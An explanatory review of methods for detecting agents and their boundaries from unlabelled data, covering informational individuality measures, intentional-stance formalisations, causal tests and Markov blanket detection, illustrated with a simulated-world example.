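# Methods for detecting agents and their boundaries from outside a system

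## What it means to detect an agent without knowing where it is

Agent detection means working out, from measurements of a system, whether it contains an agent, which parts make up the agent, and what the agent aims at. Biehl (2017), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, uses a common definition of an agent as an entity that acts, perceives and pursues goals. People are the standard example, but animals and bacteria also qualify on most accounts. Biologists want detection methods so they can recognise unfamiliar kinds of living individuals. AI safety researchers want them because an AI system that competently pursues a goal may be dangerous. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, add that people analysing such systems often just assume where the agent is, and that a wrong assumption can spoil the safety analysis.

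Suppose a programmer runs a small simulated world for ten thousand time steps and saves its state to a table, with one row per step and one column for each of thirty quantities. Three columns hold the position and hunger of a grazing animal. Two hold the position and speed of a boulder on a slope. Two more hold the temperature of a hut and the setting of its heater, and the rest hold rainfall, sunlight, plant cover and the like. The programmer deletes the headings, shuffles the columns and hands the table to an analyst, who must find out whether anything in that world is an agent.

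Column headings would make the job nearly trivial. From a heading like "animal, east–west position", the analyst could tell which other columns belong with that one, and that the group describes the kind of thing that has purposes. *The Information Theory of Individuality* (Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues, 2014) describes roughly the position of an analyst without headings. In its example, imaginary visitors to an exoplanet want to pick out the individuals there from a quantitative survey, with very little idea of what life there is like. The laws of physics don't help either, because, as Biehl observes, they are the same in a volume of space that contains a human and in one that does not. In the simulation, likewise, a single program updates all thirty columns, so any difference between the animal and the boulder has to lie in the pattern of the numbers.

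### Three questions about one table

"Is there an agent in here?" runs together three questions that a method may answer separately:

- Which variables belong together as one thing, and which belong to its surroundings?
- Does that thing act for a goal?
- What is the goal?

Grouping variables is separate from identifying a goal. The boulder's position and speed predict each other from step to step, so an analyst would be right to group them, but the boulder has no goal. Biehl makes the same point with soap bubbles, which are entities but not agents. Grouping can also be hard where purpose seems obvious. Krakauer and colleagues discuss ant colonies, in which most workers never reproduce and the ants are not always in physical contact. It is unclear whether the individual is the ant, the colony or both.

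An analyst usually has to decide which parts of a system belong together before testing whether they form an agent. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) uses a four-part account of agency: a system must have a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, be the source of its own actions, have goals or norms, and adapt its behaviour in light of them. Nobody can check whether an action came from inside the system before settling what counts as inside. Biehl gives a related reason. Goals show up in sequences of actions and perceptions over time, and an analyst can only assemble such a sequence after deciding whose actions they are. Kenton and colleagues, however, start with a list of variables and look for decisions and objectives among them without specifying the decision-maker in advance.

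The other two questions, whether a thing acts for a goal and which goal it has, are separate, because any behaviour fits some goal. Abel and colleagues cite a classical result from inverse reinforcement learning, the field that infers goals from behaviour. A reward of zero for every outcome is consistent with anything a system does, since every action is optimal when no outcome is better than another. Less trivially, a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees looks like a device with the goal of 20 degrees. Evidence that the animal pursues something must therefore come from elsewhere, for instance from how much the goal helps predict what the animal does next. Even when the analyst is confident that the animal has a goal, they may not know which. If it always walks to where the plants are thickest, it may be after food or shade, and the table may contain no period when the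 two were in different places.

### What decision theory and reinforcement learning take as given

Neither of the two main bodies of theory about agents is much help with grouping, because both begin after somebody has done it.

Kenton and colleagues give the example of a mouse that stands in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the side it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slides to the opposite side. Cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. The mouse's *utility*, a number for how good an outcome is, equals 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 otherwise. Choosing right has an expected utility of 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and choosing left has 0.30. The mouse's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it observes, and the best policy here is to choose right.

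That is a simple case of expected utility theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, the theory's core instruction is to prefer the option with the greatest expected value, where "value" means value according to the agent in question. The calculation needs the mouse's options and utility as inputs, so it can't be used to discover that there is a mouse.

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program improves its behaviour through reward. Sutton and Barto (2018), in the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, divide the world into an agent, which sends out actions, and an environment, which returns states and rewards. Their general rule is that anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily lies outside it, so a robot's motors and an animal's muscles and skeleton belong to the environment. One robot may hold several agents,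 each with its own boundary. In practice, the engineer fixes the boundary by selecting particular states, actions and rewards, and also supplies the goal, which the reward defines. An exercise in the chapter shows how many choices this leaves for a driver, whose actions could be movements of the pedals and wheel, torques at the tyres, muscle twitches or decisions about where to go. Sutton and Barto ask whether there is any fundamental reason to prefer one of these, and leave the question to the reader.

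*On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) considers a learner with a pre-processing step, which an analyst may count as part of the agent or part of the environment. Many algorithms run in exactly the same way under both descriptions, but the optimal value function, which gives the best return achievable from each situation and action, generally differs. That function therefore depends partly on where the boundary was drawn, and an analyst can't treat it as a fact about the agent alone.

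*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) calls such theories "dualistic" because they place the agent outside its world and let it interact with that world only through set channels. Real agents have no well-defined input and output channels. They are smaller than their environment and made of the same kind of parts, and the environment may even contain copies of them. Similarly, nothing in the thirty-column table marks the column for the animal's hunger as a different sort of column from the one for rainfall.

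### Measuring dependence between variables

Each column is a *variable*, a quantity that can take different values, and the whole collection of columns is the *variable set*. To find groups in it, an analyst needs a measure of how much one column reveals about another. Information theory supplies one, starting from *entropy*, the uncertainty in a variable *S* with possible values *s*ᵢ:

$$H(S) = -\sum_i P(s_i)\log_2 P(s_i)$$

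A fair coin has an entropy of one bit. A coin that always lands heads has an entropy of zero because the outcome is certain, and one that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of about 0.47 bits.

*Mutual information* is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces the uncertainty in another:

$$I(S;R) = H(R) - H(R|S)$$

Here *H*(*R*|*S*) is the uncertainty about *R* that remains once *S* is known. Suppose the heater in the hut is on half the time, and at each step it keeps its previous setting with probability 0.9. The uncertainty about its present setting is one bit, which falls to 0.47 bits once the previous setting is known. The mutual information between one step and the next is the difference, about 0.53 bits, and in this sense the heater's past carries information about its future.

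Two columns can have high mutual information without belonging to the same thing. For example, plant cover in two distant meadows rises and falls together because both get the same rain. If rainfall explains the whole connection, an analyst who knows the rainfall learns nothing more about one meadow from looking at the other. The two are then *conditionally independent* given rainfall, and their conditional mutual information, which is mutual information computed with rainfall known, is zero. Searches for a boundary rely heavily on conditional independence, since the inside and outside should be conditionally independent given a good boundary.

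Low mutual information can also mislead. Suppose two columns record independent tosses of a fair coin, and a third column is 1 when the tosses differ and 0 otherwise. Any two of these columns share zero bits, yet together they determine the third. An analyst who compares columns only in pairs will therefore miss the group.

### Observing and intervening

Mutual information is symmetric, meaning *S* provides exactly as much information about *R* as *R* does about *S*. If the animal's position is statistically related to plant cover, mutual information alone can't show whether the plants attract the animal or the animal thins the plants. Comparing the two at different time lags helps, but an unmeasured cause of both can produce the pattern expected from either explanation.

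A *causal graph* records the direction. Each variable is a node, and an arrow runs from one variable to another when the rule that produces the second depends on the first. The mouse's graph has one arrow from its choice to its position and another from its position to its utility. An *intervention* replaces the rule for a variable, in the simplest case with a fixed value, and leaves the other rules unchanged.

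Before the mouse has learned anything, it chooses a side at random. If an observer finds it on the right-hand square, the probability that it chose right is 0.75, because the ice usually lets it go where it meant to. If an experimenter instead puts it on that square, the probability stays at 0.5, because its position no longer depends on its choice. Passive records contain only observations of the first kind, so an analyst can get the second figure only by experiment or by assuming a causal graph.

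MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, writing for the Causal Incentives Working Group, use an example to explain why causality bears on agency in particular. Mr Jones turns on his sprinkler because it makes the grass green, and he would probably leave it off if the grass did not need water. "Because" here is a claim about what he would do in circumstances that may never occur, so a record of what he did may not show whether it is true.

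### The physical stance and the intentional stance

Several of the formal methods grew out of an idea of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who approached agency by way of how people explain and predict things. Someone who takes the *physical stance* towards a system predicts it from its physical make-up and the laws of physics. Someone who takes the *intentional stance* treats it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and expects it to do whatever would serve those desires if the beliefs were true. (Dennett also described a design stance, which looks to how a thing is designed. Most of the formal work ignores it.)

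*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of Dennett's cases. Saying that a falling stone "wants" to reach the ground doesn't explain its parabolic path, which Newtonian physics predicts directly. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if the temperature is below the setting, heat" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple descriptions of it. The policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is purely reactive, since it can play at a high level without searching ahead. But a mechanical description of it is a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short. The boulder and the heater in the table correspond to the stone and the thermostat. Whether the animal is more like AlphaGo depends on how complicated its movements are and how simple a goal would account for them.

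Researchers who build on Dennett disagree about what the stance should justify. Orseau and colleagues compare how well the two kinds of description account for observed behaviour. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) drops the comparison and requires only that the system's physical dynamics be consistent with its being a rational agent with beliefs and goals. (A POMDP is a decision problem in which the agent sees only part of the situation.) *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) belongs to a programme of "as-if" agency, which considers even a thermostat worth studying, whether or not it lacks some property that real agents have. The paper also cautions that its mathematics does not fully formalise Dennett's account.

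The sequel, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), poses a greater problem for detecting agents. It argues that the stance is optional, that a given system can generally be interpreted as an agent in many ways, and that it is doubtful whether agents can be distinguished from non-agents in principle. If so, a method cannot simply find agents in the analyst's table. This seems to be a stronger objection to a bare yes-or-no verdict than to comparing interpretations. An analyst can still report that a goal predicts the animal's next move better than a reaction rule does, provided the report also states which goals and rules were compared.

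Kenton and colleagues instead describe agents as systems whose outputs respond to reasons. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe works as well as one chosen for the purpose, but it is not an agent because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider. They offer this account as either an alternative to the intentional stance or an elaboration of it, depending on how one reads Dennett.

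Neither stance, however, provides a way to group the columns, because both apply to a system that someone has already picked out. Orseau and colleagues explicitly assume "a clearly identified system" with a known sequence of inputs and outputs.

### What each kind of method needs to be given

The measures of individuality score a group of variables by how well it determines its own future. These measures and the algorithms that search for a statistical boundary both address the grouping question. They need only passive records of the same quantities, measured consistently over time, so the analyst could run them on the table as it stands. The comparison of agent and device explanations addresses the two questions about goals. It needs a system with labelled inputs and outputs, a record of its behaviour and some model of its environment, so the analyst would have to group the columns first.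 The causal test checks whether behaviour adapts when its consequences change, which requires experiments. Even a very long table cannot replace them without further assumptions, but the programmer still has the simulator and can rerun the world with the heater wired to cool the hut or with the plants made poisonous.

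## Measuring how much of its own future a group of variables determines

An analyst with the unlabelled table can start by picking a few columns and checking how well their present values predict their next ones. Krakauer and colleagues base a theory of biological individuality on this check, defining an individual as a group of variables that carries information about itself from past to future. They avoid the usual criteria, such as a cell membrane or the ability to reproduce, because these may only be ways in which particular organisms hold themselves together. They also want individuality to come in degrees, occur at any scale and allow individuals inside other individuals.

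A virus's genome codes for only a small fraction of the proteins needed to make another virus, and the host cell supplies the rest. Yet the virus persists and adapts as something distinct from its host. A theory that covers such cases has to measure the contributions of both the candidate group of variables and its surroundings.

### Two ways to divide the same information

Let $S$ be the present state of the candidate system, $E$ the present state of everything else in the table, and $S'$ the system's state one step later. Together, $S$ and $E$ carry $I(S,E;S')$ bits of information about $S'$. To divide this total between them, an analyst can count everything one of them predicts alone and then add whatever the other contributes on top. Either can go first:

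$$I(S,E;S') = I(S;S') + I(E;S'\mid S)$$

$$I(S,E;S') = I(E;S') + I(S;S'\mid E)$$

Both equations hold for any data. When $S$ and $E$ predict the same thing, the first equation attributes that prediction to the system and the second attributes it to the environment.

In the 2020 journal version of the theory, Krakauer and colleagues name three of the four terms:

- **Organismal individuality**, $A^* = I(S;S')$, is how much the system's present state reveals about its next state when the analyst ignores the environment.
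- **Colonial individuality**, $A = I(S;S'\mid E)$, is how much the system's present state adds for an analyst who already knows the environment.
- **Environmental determination**, $nC = I(E;S'\mid S)$, is how much the environment adds for an analyst who already knows the system.

$nC$ stands for "non-closure", and a system with $nC = 0$ is *informationally closed*. Krakauer and colleagues note in their 2014 preprint that the environment may still influence a closed system, provided that the system's own state already predicts that influence. They also prove that once a closed system's present state is known, its earlier states add nothing to the prediction. An analyst can therefore run a partial test using only the system's own columns. If older rows of those columns improve the prediction, something outside the system is affecting it.

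Krakauer and colleagues credit the individuality measure $A$ to a 2008 paper on autonomy by Bertschinger, Olbrich, Ay and Jost, and $A^*$ to earlier work by Krakauer and Zanotto on viruses. The 2014 preprint calls both measures "autonomy". $A$ is suitable when the analyst has reason to attribute every dependence between system and environment to the environment, and $A^*$ when the system largely controls its surroundings. The analyst cannot tell from the table which situation applies.

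### Four one-bit worlds

The measures are easiest to compare in very small worlds. In each of the four below, the system and the environment hold one bit each, every bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and $S$ and $E$ together determine $S'$. The total to be divided is therefore one bit.

| World | $I(S;S')$, organismal | $I(S;S'\mid E)$, colonial | $I(E;S'\mid S)$, environmental |
|---|---|---|---|
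| The system keeps its bit; $E$ is unrelated | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The system copies $E$; $S$ is unrelated to $E$ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| $S'$ is 1 if $S$ and $E$ differ, and 0 otherwise (XOR) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The system keeps its bit; $E$ is an exact copy of $S$ | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The measures agree on the top two rows. A system that keeps its bit determines its own future, and a system that copies an unrelated environment does not.

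The XOR world has the same structure as the two coin tosses and the column that compares them, so $S$ alone does not help predict $S'$. An analyst using $A^*$ would conclude that there is no individual. But if the analyst already knows $E$, learning $S$ is enough to determine $S'$, so $A$ is one bit. By the same argument, $nC$ is also one bit. Their sum exceeds the one bit available because they come from different equations, and each counts information that the system and environment only provide jointly.

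When the environment contains an exact copy of the system, the values of $A^*$ and $A$ are reversed. The system's present state predicts its next state perfectly, so $A^*$ is 1. Once the copy's state is known, the system's own state adds no information about its next state, so $A$ is 0 and no longer identifies an individual. The measure $nC$ is also 0, because the copy adds no information beyond what the system's own state provides.

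The two measures of individuality disagree whenever the system and its environment contain overlapping information or interact. This is a serious limitation because both are true of living things. An animal's internal state partly reflects its surroundings, and its response to food depends on whether it is hungry.

### Unique, shared and synergistic information

*Partial information decomposition* is an attempt to describe this overlap directly. It divides the total into four parts: information unique to the system, information unique to the environment, information shared by both (so that either would do), and synergistic information, which is available only from the two together. The three measures then become sums:

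$$A^* = \text{shared} + \text{unique to } S$$

$$A = \text{synergistic} + \text{unique to } S$$

$$nC = \text{synergistic} + \text{unique to } E$$

The bit in the XOR world is entirely synergistic and the bit in the copy world is entirely shared, which explains their rows in the table. Subtracting the second equation from the first shows that $A^* - A$ is shared information minus synergistic information. Krakauer and colleagues call this difference *non-trivial informational closure*, or NTIC. In the journal version, they treat it as a kind of nature–nurture balance between information about the environment that the system already contains and information it must obtain by continuing to interact with it.

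The 2014 preprint and the 2020 journal version interpret these quantities differently. In the preprint, Krakauer and colleagues expected $A^* - A$ to be high for a colony or community, where individual and environment "enter into complex synergistic relationships". That can't be right as stated, because synergy lowers $A^* - A$, which is −1 for XOR. In the journal version, they instead describe colonies using $A$, which rises with synergy.

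Researchers have not agreed on a definition of the four parts. Ordinary mutual information supplies only three independent numbers, so fixing four unknowns requires an extra rule, and Krakauer and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have published several competing ones. The choice makes no difference in the one-bit worlds as long as no part can be negative, but it matters in slightly richer cases. Suppose a system holds two bits, keeps one of them, and at each step overwrites the other with a fresh random bit from the environment. $A^*$, $A$ and $nC$ all equal 1 and the total is 2. The equations hold if the system and the environment each contribute one unique bit, which is the natural description, but they hold equally well if one bit is shared and the other synergistic, or for any mixture of the two. An analyst can calculate $A^*$, $A$ and $nC$ without choosing a rule, but how much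 of each score to attribute to the system remains open.

### Finding the edge of the system

All of this assumes that somebody has already chosen $S$. The 2014 preprint suggests finding $S$ by starting with a few variables, adding more, and stopping when adding another no longer makes the group's future easier to predict from its own variables. Krakauer and colleagues expect that adding an animal's metabolism to its motor system would help, while adding the limbs of a second animal probably would not.

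Adding unrelated variables can raise the score. Take two heaters like the one in the table, in distant huts. Each has an organismal score of about 0.53 bits, and the pair has a score of 1.06 bits, although the two are unrelated. Any column whose past helps predict its own future raises the total in the same way, including the columns for a second animal's limbs. Krakauer and colleagues prove that $A^*$ and $A$ can never fall as the system grows, and conclude that the measures cannot locate precise boundaries. An analyst who maximised either one could always end up with the whole world as the individual.

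Adding a variable to the system can raise or lower environmental determination ($nC$). The variable's influence on the rest of the system no longer counts as coming from outside, but any outside influence on the variable now does. A low $nC$ is not enough to decide where to stop adding variables, because the whole world has no environment and so its $nC$ is zero.

Krakauer and colleagues suggest penalizing larger groups, but they do not specify a penalty, and they leave the search algorithm to future work. The search is large: Bourrat (2023), in *A coarse-graining account of individuality*, counts $2^n - 2$ ways to divide $n$ variables into system and environment, which is more than a billion for thirty variables. Bourrat also notes that predictive accuracy is the only constraint in Krakauer and colleagues' theory. He contrasts the theory with an account by Libby and colleagues, who count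 a summary of many variables as describing individuals if it predicts well with limited computation. On that account, a lichen might qualify because tracking lichens takes less computation than tracking every alga and fungus.

### Groups of species in a simulated ecosystem

Rajpal, von Stengel and colleagues (2025), in *Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems*, corrected for group size by dividing $A^*$ by the number of variables in the group. Their test case was Tangled Nature, a simulated ecosystem with 1,024 possible species, each represented by a string of ten bits. Organisms die at random and reproduce with a probability that depends on how crowded the ecosystem is and on the populations of the species that help or harm them. Mutations flip bits in the offspring, making them members of other species. No rule in the model refers to groups of species.

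For each mutation rate, Rajpal and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations of 100,000 generations. They scored groups of one to fifteen species on how well the group's current population sizes predicted its next ones. At low mutation rates, groups of three to nine species scored higher per species than single species did. Groups of five or six scored best at mutation rates up to 0.03, and groups of three scored best at 0.04. Single species scored best at 0.042 and 0.045, and no stable populations formed beyond about 0.05. When the researchers gave every interaction the same strength, no group structure appeared beyond pairs. This suggests that the larger groups depend on an uneven pattern of helping and harming, and the researchers found a marked predator–prey relationship in groups of six.

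The experiment is decent evidence that the measure can detect organisation that nobody wrote into a model. It is weaker evidence that the measure can find boundaries, because the published scores are averages over many sampled groups. They show which group size scores highest, but not which six species belong together. The ecosystem's statistics also change over time, so the estimates compare populations across the 10,000 runs at the same generation. A lasting difference between one run and another would therefore also count as persistence. An analyst with a single table has no other runs to compare, and would have to assume that the statistics of the world stay roughly constant.

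Dividing by size also penalises groups whose parts closely mirror one another. The two unrelated heaters score 0.53 bits per column whether measured together or separately, as they should. But if two columns record the same heater, they carry only 0.53 bits together, so the score drops to about 0.27 per column. The penalty is awkward for a theory of individuals, because biologists commonly treat tight coordination among parts as a mark of an individual.

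### Individual cells in a family

A second application used living cells. For *Community First Theory*, Ikegami, Kojima and Kashiwagi (2026) filmed *Tetrahymena*, a swimming single-celled organism, in chambers 0.8 millimetres across. Each recording began with one cell and continued until that cell had divided into eight. They tracked 105 cells across seven recordings. They treated one cell's kinetic energy, calculated from its speed, as the system, and the average kinetic energy of the other cells in the chamber as the environment.

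Ikegami and colleagues calculated $A^* - A$ for each cell and compared it with values obtained after shuffling the other cells' records. If a cell's movement was related to its siblings' movement, they called the cell "coupled" when $A^* - A$ was higher than chance would explain and "information-closed" when it was indistinguishable from chance. Coupled cells made up 97% of all cells early in life, 38% in the middle phase and 75% shortly before the next division. Information-closed cells made up 1%, 27% and 13% in the same phases.

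The researchers interpret the middle phase as a period when cells become individuals without leaving their community. The one-bit worlds give some reason to doubt this, because $A^* - A$ is zero both for a system that keeps its own bit and for one that copies an unrelated environment. A value near zero therefore can't show that a cell determines its own future. The word "closed" is also misleading here. For Krakauer and colleagues, a closed system has $nC = 0$, but by Ikegami and colleagues' algebra, when $A^* - A$ is zero, $nC$ equals all the information that the siblings carry about the cell's next state.

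The information-closed category also depends on failing to detect an effect, and the effects were small, averaging about 0.03 bits in the middle phase. Some independent evidence suggests the category is meaningful, since information-closed cells moved less like their parents than coupled cells did (corrected *p* = 0.041). But the test across all three groups gave *p* = 0.051, so the result needs repeating with more families.

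### What can earn a high score

Suppose one column of the table records the hour hand of a clock, which moves through twelve positions in order. Its present position determines the next one, so its organismal score is $\log_2 12$, or about 3.6 bits. If nothing else in the world is related to the clock, its colonial score is the same and its $nC$ is zero. The clock is a better individual on these measures than an animal that wanders unpredictably in search of food, so a high score is no evidence of agency. Krakauer and colleagues may not object to this, since they never claim that individuals need goals, and they expect $nC$ to pick out structures such as vortices in a fluid.

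Successfully pursuing a goal can even lower the score. $A^*$ can't exceed the entropy of $S'$, because the uncertainty removed can't be more than there was to begin with. If a heater keeps a hut at exactly 20 degrees, the temperature column never changes, so its entropy and score are both zero. An unheated hut whose temperature drifts slowly with the seasons scores higher. Krakauer and colleagues partly anticipate this problem by saying that a full account also needs a "robustness requirement", under which an individual has mechanisms that monitor its internal state and limit deviations. They rely on this requirement to separate living things from other physical objects, but none of their three measures includes it.

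The length of a time step also affects the result. An analyst who records the heater's setting at every tenth step gets a score below 0.01 bits instead of 0.53, because after ten steps the heater is nearly as likely to have the opposite setting as the same one. In a Santa Fe Institute news article, Krakauer makes the broader point that what we find depends on what the observer can see.

A more basic difficulty is that all three measures describe correlations. In the journal version, Krakauer and colleagues simulate a one-bit system and a one-bit environment, with adjustable strengths for the system's memory, the environment's influence and the interaction between them. One of their environments is random, and another keeps its state about 98% of the time. For a system that perfectly copies the random environment, $A^*$ is 0 and $nC$ is 1, as in the second row of the table. For a system that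 perfectly copies the persistent one, $A^*$ rises to 0.87 bits and $nC$ falls to 0.13.

Krakauer and colleagues describe this kind of change as the system adapting to its environment and internalising the flow of information from it. But a weathervane in a steady wind would give the same measurements. Its present direction predicts its next one, but the wind determines both.

The colonial measure gives the right answer for the weathervane, because $A$ is zero in both environments. It gives the wrong answer when the system keeps its own bit and the environment happens to contain a copy. No measure calculated from the table could get both cases right, because if $S$ and $E$ are always equal, "the system keeps its bit" and "the system copies the environment" produce exactly the same rows. An experimenter could tell them apart by flipping $S$ and leaving $E$ alone. The flipped value would last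 if the system keeps its bit, but would vanish at the next step if the system copies the environment.

Environmental determination has the same weakness. Rajpal and colleagues note that in their model it equals *transfer entropy*, a widely used measure of information flow from one variable to another. Despite its name, transfer entropy can be positive even when the first variable has no effect on the second, as with barometer readings and rainfall.

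### Identical copies

*Individuality from information and intervention* (Doubrovinski, 2026) starts from the problem of copies. Two exact copies of an object have the same content, so no measure of content can show whether they are two individuals. Doubrovinski instead distinguishes them by where perturbations travel, since disturbing one copy changes its own future but may leave the other's unchanged. The theory applies to cellular automata, which are grids of cells that all update by the same local rule. One proof constructs two automata with identical undisturbed histories, each containing the same two copies in the same places. No analysis of the recorded history could tell these automata apart, yet a change to the first copy reaches the second in only one of them. A second construction shows that individuality depends on how much information passes between regions, as well as on which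 regions affect which.

Doubrovinski's two main definitions compare a source region with a target region at the same time or later. An experimenter replaces the source's content with each possible alternative while keeping the rest of the grid fixed. The source *transmits* to the target at level $k$ if two conditions hold. First, a program of at most $k$ bits can locate the target from the rule, the times, and the source's position and surroundings. Second, for at least three quarters of the replacements, a program of at most $k$ bits can recover the replacement from the target's content. The source is *separated* from the target at level $k$ if, for at least three quarters of the replacements, the target's content carries at most $k$ bits of information about the replacement. Information is measured by the length of the shortest program that produces a string, so the definitions apply to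 a single history without needing probabilities for different histories. A lineage is a series of regions that changes gradually in content and carries its own perturbations forward. Lineages that can pass perturbations to each other belong to the same individual.

The main result concerns the parity rule, under which a cell becomes 1 if an odd number of its four neighbours are 1, and 0 otherwise. A square pattern $q$ cells wide splits into four separated individuals by step $q$, one moving in each direction. At every later step that is a power of two, each of the four is an exact copy of the original. The split holds for values of $k$ from a small constant up to roughly $q^2$, the number of bits in the pattern. However, the theorem covers every starting pattern, including an empty square. Doubrovinski also proves that under this rule there is no reason to prefer the parent's region to any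 other of the same shape. The theory therefore seems better at tracing what becomes of a chosen region than at choosing one. The paper is a new preprint, and it declares that an AI system, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, formulated the definitions, proved the results and wrote the text under the author's direction, so the proofs need independent checking before anyone relies on them.

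## Searching unlabelled data for a boundary

The individuality measures score a group of columns that somebody has already chosen. A second family of methods searches for the edge of the group. If some columns belong to a separate thing, the rest of the world should affect its inside only through the columns at its edge. An analyst who knows those edge columns should learn nothing more about the inside by looking at the outside. A set of variables with this property is called a *Markov blanket*.

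### The independence a blanket must provide

The idea comes from Judea Pearl's work on probability in graphs. In a causal graph, the blanket of a group consists of its parents (the variables that directly affect it), its children (the variables it directly affects) and the other parents of those children. The two coin tosses from earlier show why the other parents matter. Suppose the group is the first toss, and its child is the column that records whether the tosses differ. An analyst who knows only whether the tosses differ can still learn the first toss by looking up the second, so the blanket must include the second toss.

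Researchers who study living things usually divide the blanket into *sensory* variables, $s$, and *active* variables, $a$, as in *The Markov blankets of life* (Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues, 2018). *Internal* variables, $\mu$, lie inside the boundary, and *external* variables, $\eta$, lie outside it. *Some Interesting Observations on the Free Energy Principle* (Friston, Da Costa and Parr, 2021) defines sensory variables as those that internal variables do not directly influence, and active variables as those that external variables do not directly influence.

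Suppose the programmer had also recorded what the grazing animal sees and eats, and how it moves its legs and jaws. Its hunger would be internal, what it sees and eats would be sensory, its movements would be active, and the plants and rainfall would be external. From one time step to the next, the blanket has to satisfy

$$P(\mu_{t+1},\eta_{t+1}\mid \mu_t,s_t,a_t)=P(\mu_{t+1}\mid \mu_t,s_t,a_t)\;P(\eta_{t+1}\mid \mu_t,s_t,a_t)$$

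Once the analyst knows the animal's present hunger, what it is seeing and eating, and how it is moving, its next hunger level is independent of the next rainfall figure.

This condition can miss a direct influence. Imagine a fresh coin toss outside the animal at every step, with heads making it hungrier by some route that bypasses its senses and mouth. The next toss has nothing to do with the present one, so the next toss and the next hunger level are still independent, and the equation holds. A stricter test checks whether the present outside helps predict the next inside:

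$$I(\mu_{t+1};\eta_t\mid \mu_t,s_t,a_t)=0$$

The coin fails this test. A full test would also run in the opposite direction, to catch internal variables that directly change the outside.

### Influence over time and correlation at one moment

Most research on these blankets belongs to the *free energy principle*, a theory developed mainly by the neuroscientist Karl Friston. Its central claim is that anything that maintains itself in a steady state can be described as making inferences about its surroundings. In *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2021) found two different definitions of a blanket in the theory's literature. One requires that the inside and outside not directly drive each other. The other requires that they be independent at any single moment, given the blanket's state at that moment. Biehl and his co-authors gave counterexamples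 showing that neither condition implies the other.

The animal shows how the first condition can hold without the second. After heavy rain it eats well, so the next day it is full and the ground is still wet. Its fullness is correlated with the wet ground, but what it sees and eats today may not explain the correlation, because the rain affected its fullness through what it ate yesterday. An analyst who tests each row of the table separately could therefore reject a boundary that would pass if they read the rows in order.

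Friston and colleagues agreed that the two conditions are independent, but replied that the free energy principle applies only to systems that meet both. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (Beck and Ramstead, 2025) avoids the second condition by defining a blanket over whole histories. Beck and Ramstead note that when a system's parts interact only through a boundary, that boundary generally does not appear in the system's long-run statistics.

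### Too many labellings and too many blankets

The simplest way to find a blanket is to try every possible labelling. Each column can be internal, external, sensory or active, so twenty columns allow $4^{20}$ labellings, or about 1.1 trillion. Testing them all would take almost 13 days at a million labellings a second. The thirty-column table allows $4^{30}$ labellings, which would take more than 36,000 years at the same rate. If labels can change from one row to the next, ten columns over two rows allow as many labellings as twenty columns with fixed labels. Blanket detection is NP-hard even when boundaries stay fixed, so no known method stays fast in every case as the number of variables grows.

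Most systems contain far too many blankets, so a faster computer would not be enough. In a row of cells, for example, each cell's next state might depend on its own present state and those of its two neighbours. A single cell at one moment then has a blanket of ten: three cells one step earlier, three cells one step later, and the two nearest cells on each side at the same moment, which help determine those later cells. Every cell has such a blanket at every moment, simply because of how the cells are connected. As Beck and Ramstead put it, a blanket shows only that a system could be divided at that point.

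Earlier work on the free energy principle therefore added a rule that the elements making up an object and its blanket must stay the same elements over time. Beck and Ramstead argue that this rule picks out the wrong things. It excludes a flame moving along a fuse, because the flame burns different material at each moment, but it admits any arbitrary stretch of the fuse. They instead choose the boundary that gives the simplest description of how the whole system changes.

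### Dynamic Markov blanket detection

Beck and Ramstead's algorithm takes as input several measurements of each small element of a system at each moment, such as the angle and speed of each ball in a toy. It assumes that a few hidden summary variables drive everything in the data, and it fits a model in which those variables already have a boundary between them, rather than testing labellings one at a time.

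The summaries come in three blocks, for the environment ($\eta$), the boundary ($b$) and the object ($\mu$). Each block contains a few numbers, and they change according to

$$\begin{pmatrix}\eta'\\ b'\\ \mu'\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}A_{\eta\eta}&A_{\eta b}&0\\ A_{b\eta}&A_{bb}&A_{b\mu}\\ 0&A_{\mu b}&A_{\mu\mu}\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}\eta\\ b\\ \mu\end{pmatrix}+\text{constant}+\text{noise}$$

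The zero in the top row stops the object from directly affecting the environment, and the zero in the bottom row stops the environment from directly affecting the object, so all influence between them must pass through $b$.

Every element also has a label at each moment: environment, boundary or object. Its label determines which block of summaries generates its measurements. Labels can change over time, which allows an object to move through a medium or exchange material with its surroundings. The algorithm learns the probabilities of these changes, but an element must spend time in the boundary before it can switch between environment and object.

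The labels, the summaries and the model's parameters are all unknown at the start, so the algorithm estimates them in turn. It calculates how probable each label is given its current estimate of the summaries, re-estimates the summaries given those labels, updates the parameters, and repeats. This procedure is a form of variational inference, which replaces an intractable probability calculation with the search for a good approximation. If $y$ is the data, $h$ is everything unknown and $q$ is the current approximate distribution over $h$, the algorithm tries to maximise the right-hand side of

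$$\log p(y)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_q\left[\log p(y,h)-\log q(h)\right]$$

The right-hand side is called the *evidence lower bound*. It rises when the model fits the data better and falls when the model is more complex than the data support, so maximizing it also favours simpler models. Separate runs can end with different boundaries, so Beck and Ramstead ran the algorithm at least ten times on each system and kept the run with the highest bound. This does not guarantee that they found the best boundary.

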